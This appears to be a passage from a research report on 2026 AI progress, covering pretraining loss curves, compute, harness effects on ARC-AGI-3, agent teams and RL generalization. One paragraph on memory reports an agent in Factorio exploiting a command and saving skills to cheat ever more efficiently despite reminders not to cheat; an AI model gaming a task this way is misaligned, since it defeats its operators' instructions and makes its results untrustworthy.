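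The evidence is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimated acceleration also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included models from other companies.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gave too much credit to AI assistance. Researchers who get more ideas from AI also need more chips to test them, so Anthropic would have had good reason to increase its compute for experiments at the same time. He uses a formula proposed by Greenblatt:

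software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles research labour but the company gets no more chips, progress is about 1.5 times (2^0.55) as fast. For progress to double, R&D compute has to double as well. Once Tadepalli allows for the growth in Anthropic's R&D compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The result depends on how easily labour can replace compute, though he argues that his main conclusion does not require this exact formula.

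METR and Tadepalli could both be right about compute, since larger training runs and more experiments are different uses of it. Kaplan likewise considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, though he expects single runs to matter less. A lab may therefore improve its agent more by testing a hundred small changes to its training methods than by making the final run larger.

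## What do the published pretraining loss curves show?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their models over time. In 2024 and early 2025, both companies made their models much more capable while loss hardly changed, so work done after pretraining can add a great deal of capability. In 2026 loss fell faster at both companies, and their strongest models have the lowest loss. The curves alone cannot show how much of the progress in 2026 came from pretraining, because post-training was improving at the same time.

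### The two charts

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He argues that the many methods used in AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. His chart plots log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, against release date. It runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November 2026.

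The test text is OpenAI's internal code, and OpenAI has relied on such a test for some time. *GPT 4.5*, notes on an interview with that model's developers, quotes one of them as saying that the company's codebase works well as a test because "we know is not out there". A model that had seen the text in training could score well by remembering it.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and the unreleased model 0.732. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

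杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki links these levels to abilities. At GPT-4's level, models could reason step by step well enough to make the later o-series possible. Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model began solving long-standing open problems at about 0.76. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also proposed that developers pace their work by agreeing on limits to loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this idea good but weaker than other ways of slowing down.

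Kaplan, who published Anthropic's curve in response, calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stresses that it does not depend on RL, and so misses much of what makes a model capable. 机器之心 lists the values from his charts:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
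| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130, 132.9 and 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Fall 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
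| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. A model can therefore get a score without taking every test. On Epoch AI's own version, the best score has been rising by about 17 points a year.

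### Why the companies' losses are not comparable

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is more than three times that of Fable 5.2, yet the two models score 176.4 and 179.4 on Anthropic's index. The difference in loss must come largely from how each company measures it. Each company tests on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Kaplan says that only the slopes of the curves can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

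The average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90, for a total loss of 270. If a second tokenizer splits the same file into 270 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 1.00. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file removes this effect, which is why many researchers report bits per byte.

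One company's results are also hard to convert to the other's test. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the pretraining data and tokenizer determine how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another, while model size has little influence. OpenAI and Anthropic train on different data, so a conversion that worked for GPT models could be wrong for Claude.

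Even the slopes may depend on the text used to measure loss. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* and found that the gaps between losses on different texts change as training compute grows. A company that tests on the kind of code its newer models learn best would see a steeper curve, even if its models were not improving faster in general.

Measured loss can rise without the finished product getting worse. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and testing a model on text in an unfamiliar format. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be very capable.

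The capability scores are also hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. The three-point lead of Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore unreliable. Comparing models from the same company avoids most of these problems.

### Models with similar loss and different abilities

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months. OpenAI's models of the same period show a larger gain:

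| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index score rose by 22 points while pretraining loss fell by only 0.002. This fits outside reports that both models started from the same base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to RL. Some of it also came from inference compute, since o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o, write out long reasoning before they answer. That reasoning raises the index score without affecting pretraining loss.

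GPT-4.5 had clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. For a company choosing between the two in early 2025, RL on the older base model was the better investment. But GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. Better pretraining and nine months of progress in post-training probably each account for part of that lead.

The table has no model with GPT-4.5's loss and o3's RL. If such a model scored about 159, the gains from pretraining and RL would add up (127 for GPT-4o, plus 10 for the better base and 22 for RL and reasoning). A higher score would mean that RL achieves more on a better base. OpenAI has published no such result, so we can't tell from its curve which is true.

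### Lower loss in the newer models

Fable 5 scored 29 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its loss was 0.029 lower. Anthropic's three unreleased models follow the same pattern over a much shorter time. Between August and November 2026, their loss fell from 0.238 to 0.225 and their score rose by 10.5 points. The Sonnet models had gained the same amount with no change in loss.

Post-training also continued to raise scores. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than the unreleased August model, with almost the same loss. The newest models therefore combine better pretraining with better post-training, and a chart of loss and score can't show how much each contributed.

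Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to divide it statistically for models that anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the loss of their base models on text newer than any of their training data. He then fitted

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

- ECI is the score of the finished model on Epoch AI's index.
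- b is the change in score that goes with a change in the base model's loss.
- c is the yearly rise in score among models with the same loss.

The estimate of c, the improvement that would occur at constant loss, is 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any fall in loss. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

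The 52% covers everything that improved apart from base-model loss, including RL, supervised fine-tuning and longer reasoning. The figure comes from comparing released models, not from an experiment. Developers that pretrain well may also be good at post-training, in which case the formula would attribute some of post-training's effect to pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models such as GPT and Claude.

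He is even less sure what would happen if loss stopped falling. During the period he studied, each new round of post-training could start from a better base model. In the chess experiments described earlier, models with lower loss gained more from the same RL, which suggests that post-training progress would slow if base models stayed the same. Larsen and colleagues consider the question open, and find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers.

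### OpenAI's sharp fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's chart for METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at roughly 4 to 10 times. The new slope depends on a few points from 2026, because OpenAI published figures for only 13 models and the fit leaves out the unreleased one.

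Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in early 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Capability began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI found that ECI sped up from April of that year and that METR's time horizon had a smaller acceleration, of 40%, from October.

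Three METR researchers offered an explanation in a December 5 note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that a model's score depends on its base model's loss and on how well it uses additional output tokens. OpenAI's models improved in these two areas at different times. As an invented example, if the models gained 14 points from better token use and 3 from lower loss in 2025, and the reverse in 2026, they would gain 17 points in both years and the index would show no break. If the explanation is right, scores on answers limited to few tokens should have risen faster in 2026 than in 2025.

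gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler account of the fall itself. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all that research together and use computing power it had not yet been able to put into pretraining. On this account the steep slope is a period of catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is used up.

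Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. The later decline was roughly twice as fast, compared with seven times as fast at OpenAI. METR notes that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so the company had less to catch up on. The doubling may be slightly overstated, because the last point is an unreleased model while the earlier ones are products.

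Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artifact. Newer models train on more code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov's own results changed little whether he used code, web pages or a mixture, though he could not test OpenAI's models. OpenAI also switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer fits more text into each token, the chart would understate the progress between those two models, making the early slope look too flat and the later break too sharp. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole effect is an artifact, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

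Equal falls in loss also may not bring equal gains in ability. No model can achieve a lower loss than an ideal predictor, whose loss is the constant E in the Chinchilla formula. Nobody knows the value of E for OpenAI's test. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would remove nearly half of the avoidable loss if E were 0.60, but only a fifth if E were 0.20.

In another LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that capability trends are easier to understand one company at a time. The thread shows the ECI trend for OpenAI's models becoming about twice as steep in 2024, and the trend for Anthropic's models doing the same in late 2025. Both changes could reflect the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. If so, neither company's acceleration came mainly from pretraining. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to help from coding agents,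 and the timing alone cannot rule that out.

### How loss can fall without more compute

A loss curve can steepen without larger training runs. Anthropic's loss fell in 2026 even though most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Researchers call this kind of progress, in which the same result takes fewer FLOPs, a gain in compute efficiency. Kaplan considers a model's loss a much better guide to its capability than its training compute.

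Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much of this progress came from better data and how much from better models. (Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not Kourabi's co-author.) For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text dataset and a published method for building and training a model. They then trained models using methods and data from different years, such as a 2019 method with 2025 data.

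Patel and Han measured progress on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Loss on one fixed text would have been misleading, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs of training compute, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is nearly a doubling every year.

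The 2019 data consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers could filter much larger scrapes of the internet with a model trained to recognize useful text. Filtering matters most for small models, which have little spare capacity. A large model can learn from poorer text, and it may do worse if developers filter so strictly that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times.

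Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many of the changes they tested, such as those that keep training stable, were valuable because they let developers use far more compute. An experiment with a small fixed budget cannot measure that benefit. They also did not test synthetic data, which leading labs use widely. If synthetic text cannot extend the supply, gains from data may slow, because filtering the same internet more carefully can only help so much.

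Magic, a startup that builds coding models, reports a much larger gain at a larger scale. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares its models with the best base models that anyone can download. These are its results in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Model | Relative training compute | Private code | Research papers | Worked mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, smaller run | 1 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
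| Magic, larger run | About 10 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 50 | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |

The smaller run took about 10²³ FLOPs and cost roughly $500,000. The larger run cost about $4 million, and Magic estimates that matching it with DeepSeek's methods would cost more than $100 million. To make the test fair, Magic used code bought from other startups and recent papers with few citations, and removed any document that shared 96 consecutive characters with its training data.

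Magic's advantage varies widely with the text. Its method was 120 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro on computer science papers but only 21 times as efficient on mathematics papers. On the worked solutions, its advantage over NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was much smaller, at 15 times. Magic wants to build the best model for coding and AI research, and it gave subjects such as local news and sport less weight in its training data. A single efficiency figure therefore depends partly on which text a company chooses to test.

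Leading companies may already have some of the same improvements. On private code, Magic was 31 times as efficient as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Magic cites results suggesting that the later Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as K2. If those gains carry over to Magic's test, Magic would be 9 to 12 times as efficient as the newer models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release their base models, so Magic could not compare itself with them.

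These results are for base models only. Magic plans to add RL for agents, but its published losses do not show how well the model would then perform as an agent.

Magic attributes its progress to the multiplied effects of tens of changes to the model, training procedure and data. It also found that many changes that improve tiny models do not help large ones. Patel and Han's figures may therefore not hold for large models, since their largest compute budget was about a ten-thousandth of the compute in Magic's smaller run.

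## How much of an agent's ability comes from the software around the model?

Changing the harness, the software around the model, can raise an agent's score by about 30 percentage points on one task and make little difference on another. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prime Agent* that the choice of harness mattered little compared with the variation between runs in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

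### What a harness does

The harness sets which tools the model can use and the format of its requests. Most harnesses offer a fixed list of tools. Prime Agent, a harness from Prime Intellect, instead gives the model one tool, a Python session that stays open for the whole task. The model can search a large log with a few lines of code and read only the matches. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* attributes lower token use to this approach.

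Compaction is developers' term for a harness replacing older history with a summary. Cruder harnesses drop the oldest text. Prime Agent uses compaction but also saves the full history on disk, where the model can look up details the summary left out.

Memory carries information from one context window or session to the next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 ARC Prize entry in which each agent kept files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts. Memory can also preserve bad habits. While playing Factorio, a factory-building game, Prime Agent discovered a command that put resources directly into its machines. It then saved skills for cheating more and more efficiently, despite regular reminders not to cheat.

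A harness can also check the work before a run ends. Prime Agent lets the user name a command, such as one that runs the project's tests, that must succeed before the agent may finish. If the command fails, its output goes back to the model for another attempt, up to a limit on turns, tokens or time.

Finally, the model can hand part of a task to sub-agents, each with its own context window. If a sub-agent searches a hundred files, the main agent only has to read its answer.

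Some of these features compensate for weaknesses that better models don't have. Detailed prompts and retries after malformed requests matter less once a model gets its requests right. Compaction matters less as models handle longer contexts, although short contexts remain cheaper. Other features stay useful however good the model is. A model needs software to run its commands, and its parameters do not record what happened in yesterday's session. Test results are still better evidence that a repair works than the model's confidence in it, and sub-agents working in parallel can still save time.

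### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the model sees a 64×64 grid of colours and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. The agent earns credit only for completed levels, and earns less if it used more actions than people typically needed.

ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, has a standard harness that carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. Its alternative, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares them for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on games that are not public:

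| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

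Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting in the standard harness, and it cost less. The lowest setting should produce little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61-point gain presumably came from how the adapter handles the history.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while writing a sixth as many tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Sol had not been trained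 for these conditions. Much of the adapter's benefit therefore comes from removing a handicap imposed by the official harness.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether that setup used an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. The standard harness has also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced a new default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward.

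The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's contribution. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the non-public games and Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, although Sol's figure comes from the public games. By this rough comparison, moving from Sol to the newer Astra added 55 to 62 points, and the better harness 25 to 37.

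The harness also changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, evidently with an adapter, behind Astra's 100%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained the most, going from 49.8% to 97.5%.

### Prime Agent and Claude Opus 5

Prime Intellect reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when run in Prime Agent. The model's standard score is 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

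The 65-point difference overstates the effect of the harness because Prime Intellect used the 25 public games, which seem to be easier. In the standard harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the non-public ones. If the same ratio held for Opus 5, its standard score on the public games would be about 52%, and Prime Agent would have added 44 points. Karten and colleagues warn that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness. When they ran the models in Claude Code and Codex themselves, they got lower scores than the published ones, so they used the published scores.

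The result does not seem to depend on the details of Prime Agent. Strands Agents, which makes another general-purpose harness, reports 99.95% with the same model.

Software can also pass knowledge from one model to another. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which agents learn from each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. We can infer little from that score about how well the weaker model could have worked out the games without help.

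### Different models in the same harness

Karten and colleagues ran three models in Prime Agent on nine tests, most of them involving long texts or long tasks. They also ran each model in one other harness. The table gives simple averages of the nine scores:

| Model | Other harness | Average in other harness | Average in Prime Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Pi-mono | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 61.0% | 63.4% |
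| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 61.4% | 62.6% |

GLM-5.2, an open model, trailed the best closed model by 14 points in the other harnesses but by only 6 in Prime Agent, so more than half of the apparent difference came from the harness. Opus 5 and Sol gained little from Prime Agent, perhaps because their developers had already tuned their models and harnesses to work together.

These averages are only a rough guide, since the nine tests use different measures and the paper gives no margins of error. On one test, Codex scored 50% in Prime Intellect's earlier blog post but 90% in the paper. The best model depended on the task. Opus 5 led on expert questions about long documents, but it scored 4.7% on building emulators (programs that imitate old game consoles), compared with 20.8% for GLM-5.2 and 27.5% for Sol.

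In the contest to speed up training, the harness changed how models worked without clearly changing their results. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran side experiments, such as testing a new method on artificial data first, about six times as often per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code, but its final records were not clearly better.

### When teams of agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether several agents do better than one. The team, mostly at Google, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and setup. The tools, prompts and computing budget stayed the same, so a team of agents had to share what a single agent could spend alone. Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team:

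- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents talk to each other.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
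| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized | About 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized | About 21%, independent |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized | About 56%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralized |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
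| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

Teams did best when the work split naturally into parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

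Kim and colleagues suggest that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On WorkBench, however, a decentralized team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The results for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified are less certain than the others because each model attempted only 20 tasks. With so few tasks, Terminal-Bench's gain of 0.6 points is not evidence that a team helped.

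Lack of checking hurt the independent teams. They amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams, by a measure based on the extra work that coordination failures cause. The effect on final results was smaller, with teams overall failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

More capable models did better in every setup. A formula using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents predicted 36.0% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. Adding 16 terms, mostly about how the agents worked together, raised this to 37.3%. The full formula correctly predicted the best setup for 87% of held-out cases, so it is more useful for choosing between setups than for predicting a score.

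The equal budgets make this a fair test of organization, but people may be willing to pay more, up to a point, for a team that finishes sooner. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built applications, teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens and the total kept rising.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

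Running a team of agents is one way to use more inference compute, the third kind of compute that can be scaled, after pretraining and RL. By Ord's comparison, a tenfold increase in inference compute brings a larger gain than a tenfold increase in RL compute, but it also raises the cost of every task.

The simplest way to spend more is to let the model reason for longer. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, this raised Astra's score from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, the score was close to 100% at every effort level. Longer reasoning can therefore partly make up for a poor harness.

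Another way is to make several attempts and keep the best, which depends on recognizing the successful one. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, and a check accepts every correct attempt but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 20% and f at 10%, this is 0.20 / 0.28, or 71%. More attempts make it more likely that the check accepts something, but the chance of ending up with a correct result can't rise above 71%:

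| Attempts | Perfect check | Check that accepts 10% of wrong attempts | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 69% | 20% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 71% | 20% |

Hard tasks need a much better check. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the same check accepts about ten wrong attempts for every correct one, so the limit falls to 9%. Voting works only if the correct answer is the most common. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, voting will usually select the wrong one.

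Benchmark results can overstate how well an agent would do at work when researchers use the score itself to choose among attempts, because someone using the agent at work usually has no such score. Prime Agent's three runs with Opus 5 scored 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5%, but Prime Intellect also reports a best-of-three score of 99.97%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun the games that scored below 80, and kept the higher score.

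Falling prices make repeated attempts more practical. Stewart reports that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price of one attempt would buy 13 equally good ones a year later. With those 13 attempts and p at 20%, a user with a perfect check would succeed about 95% of the time, a user with the flawed check above about 70%, and a user with no check still 20%. Cheaper inference therefore helps agents most in work such as coding, where tests already exist.

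### Whether later models absorb the gains

Prime Intellect expects future models to need less guidance from prompts and to control their tools directly through code. Results on ARC-AGI-3 offer some evidence for this. In July 2026, the GPT-5.6 model Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Zeng and colleagues raised its score above 95% with a harness that had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. By September, Astra scored 99.9% on the non-public games with only retained reasoning and compaction. Astra built its own game models, search programs and planners when ARC Prize gave it a workspace for running code.

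Newer models still benefit from software that preserves their earlier work. The gap between the two harnesses fell from 37 points with Astra's first version to 30 with GPT-6.2 Astra. This is only weak evidence that the newer model needed the adapter less, because its score with the adapter could not rise further.

Training can also make a model more dependent on its harness. A model trained with its reasoning retained may do badly in a harness that discards it, as Sol did. Developers increasingly improve models and harnesses together. OpenAI updated the Codex harness alongside Astra, and reports that the combination completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol had in the existing product. Frieder's system records its agents' runs as data for further training. Prime Intellect released its harness, Prime Agent, before anyone had trained a model to use it, and thinks such training would bring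 large further gains.

A model could also take over designing the harness. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models from seven families write harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, try them on five games and revise them twice without human help. The researchers then tested every version on 20 other games. Across 27 runs, scores ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

On average, two revisions of the harness raised the score by 8.4 points on the five games used for feedback but by only 2.8 points on the other 20 (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). Choosing whichever version had done best on the five games would have raised the gain on the other 20 to 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.7). The models never kept an earlier version unchanged, and in 12 of the 27 runs the final harness scored lower on the 20 games than the first one had.

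## Do skills learned in training environments carry over to other work?

Some skills carry over. In recent experiments, agents trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on one kind of work also improved at work they had not practised, though often by less. They seem to have learned better working habits, such as checking a result before finishing, but they still relied on earlier training for most of the knowledge the new work needed.

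Whether skills carry over affects how much developers need pretraining. If skills transfer widely, a company can improve an agent at almost everything by building more of whichever environments are cheapest, such as coding ones. If skills stay narrow, each kind of work needs its own environments, and nobody will build one for a particular small firm's bookkeeping. An agent could then do that work only if its base model were broadly capable or if it could learn on the job.

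### Reasons to expect narrow skills

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, argues that pretraining makes today's models moderately good at a wide range of things, while RL makes them much better, but only at the skills it trains. A model can use what is in its context window to adapt to an unfamiliar situation, but Nesov thinks it does so only at the weaker level that comes from pretraining. If he is right, developers have to find the gaps in an agent's abilities and fill them by changing the training data.

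Nesov expects more pretraining to make models stronger, but probably not by enough to solve this problem. He thinks there is only enough natural text for one more improvement like that of 2023 to 2025. The problem might go away sooner if models learned to run RL on themselves.

Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI before joining Cursor, has also said that RL does not generalize beyond the kinds of task it trains on. He was surprised by how little changed in the world when OpenAI's models reached gold-medal level in an international programming contest, according to Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, a summary of a late-2025 interview.

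In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three AI researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described models that become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still fall short in real work, which robotics researchers call a sim-to-real gap. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, agreed and added that people are amazed by each new model but find within a month or so that it feels dumb, because its weakest abilities and poor judgment limit the rest.

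Both men were explaining a hypothetical outcome, not predicting it. In the same conversation, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge said he thought his scenario was unlikely because RL already produces some generalization in practice.

### OpenAI's agents on research work

Companies can look for a gap between training and real work by recording how agents do on tasks that employees actually give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company did this for its own researchers. It estimated how long each task would take a person and whether an agent had completed it without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

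| Delegated research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

This unevenness fits Nesov's description, but it has other possible explanations. Monitoring may be easier, since an agent that watches a run has less to get right than one that writes fast, reliable code for thousands of chips. Researchers may also give the models only the hardest parts of the serving code. To learn whether narrow training caused the difference, we would need to know how much the models were trained on each task, which OpenAI has not published.

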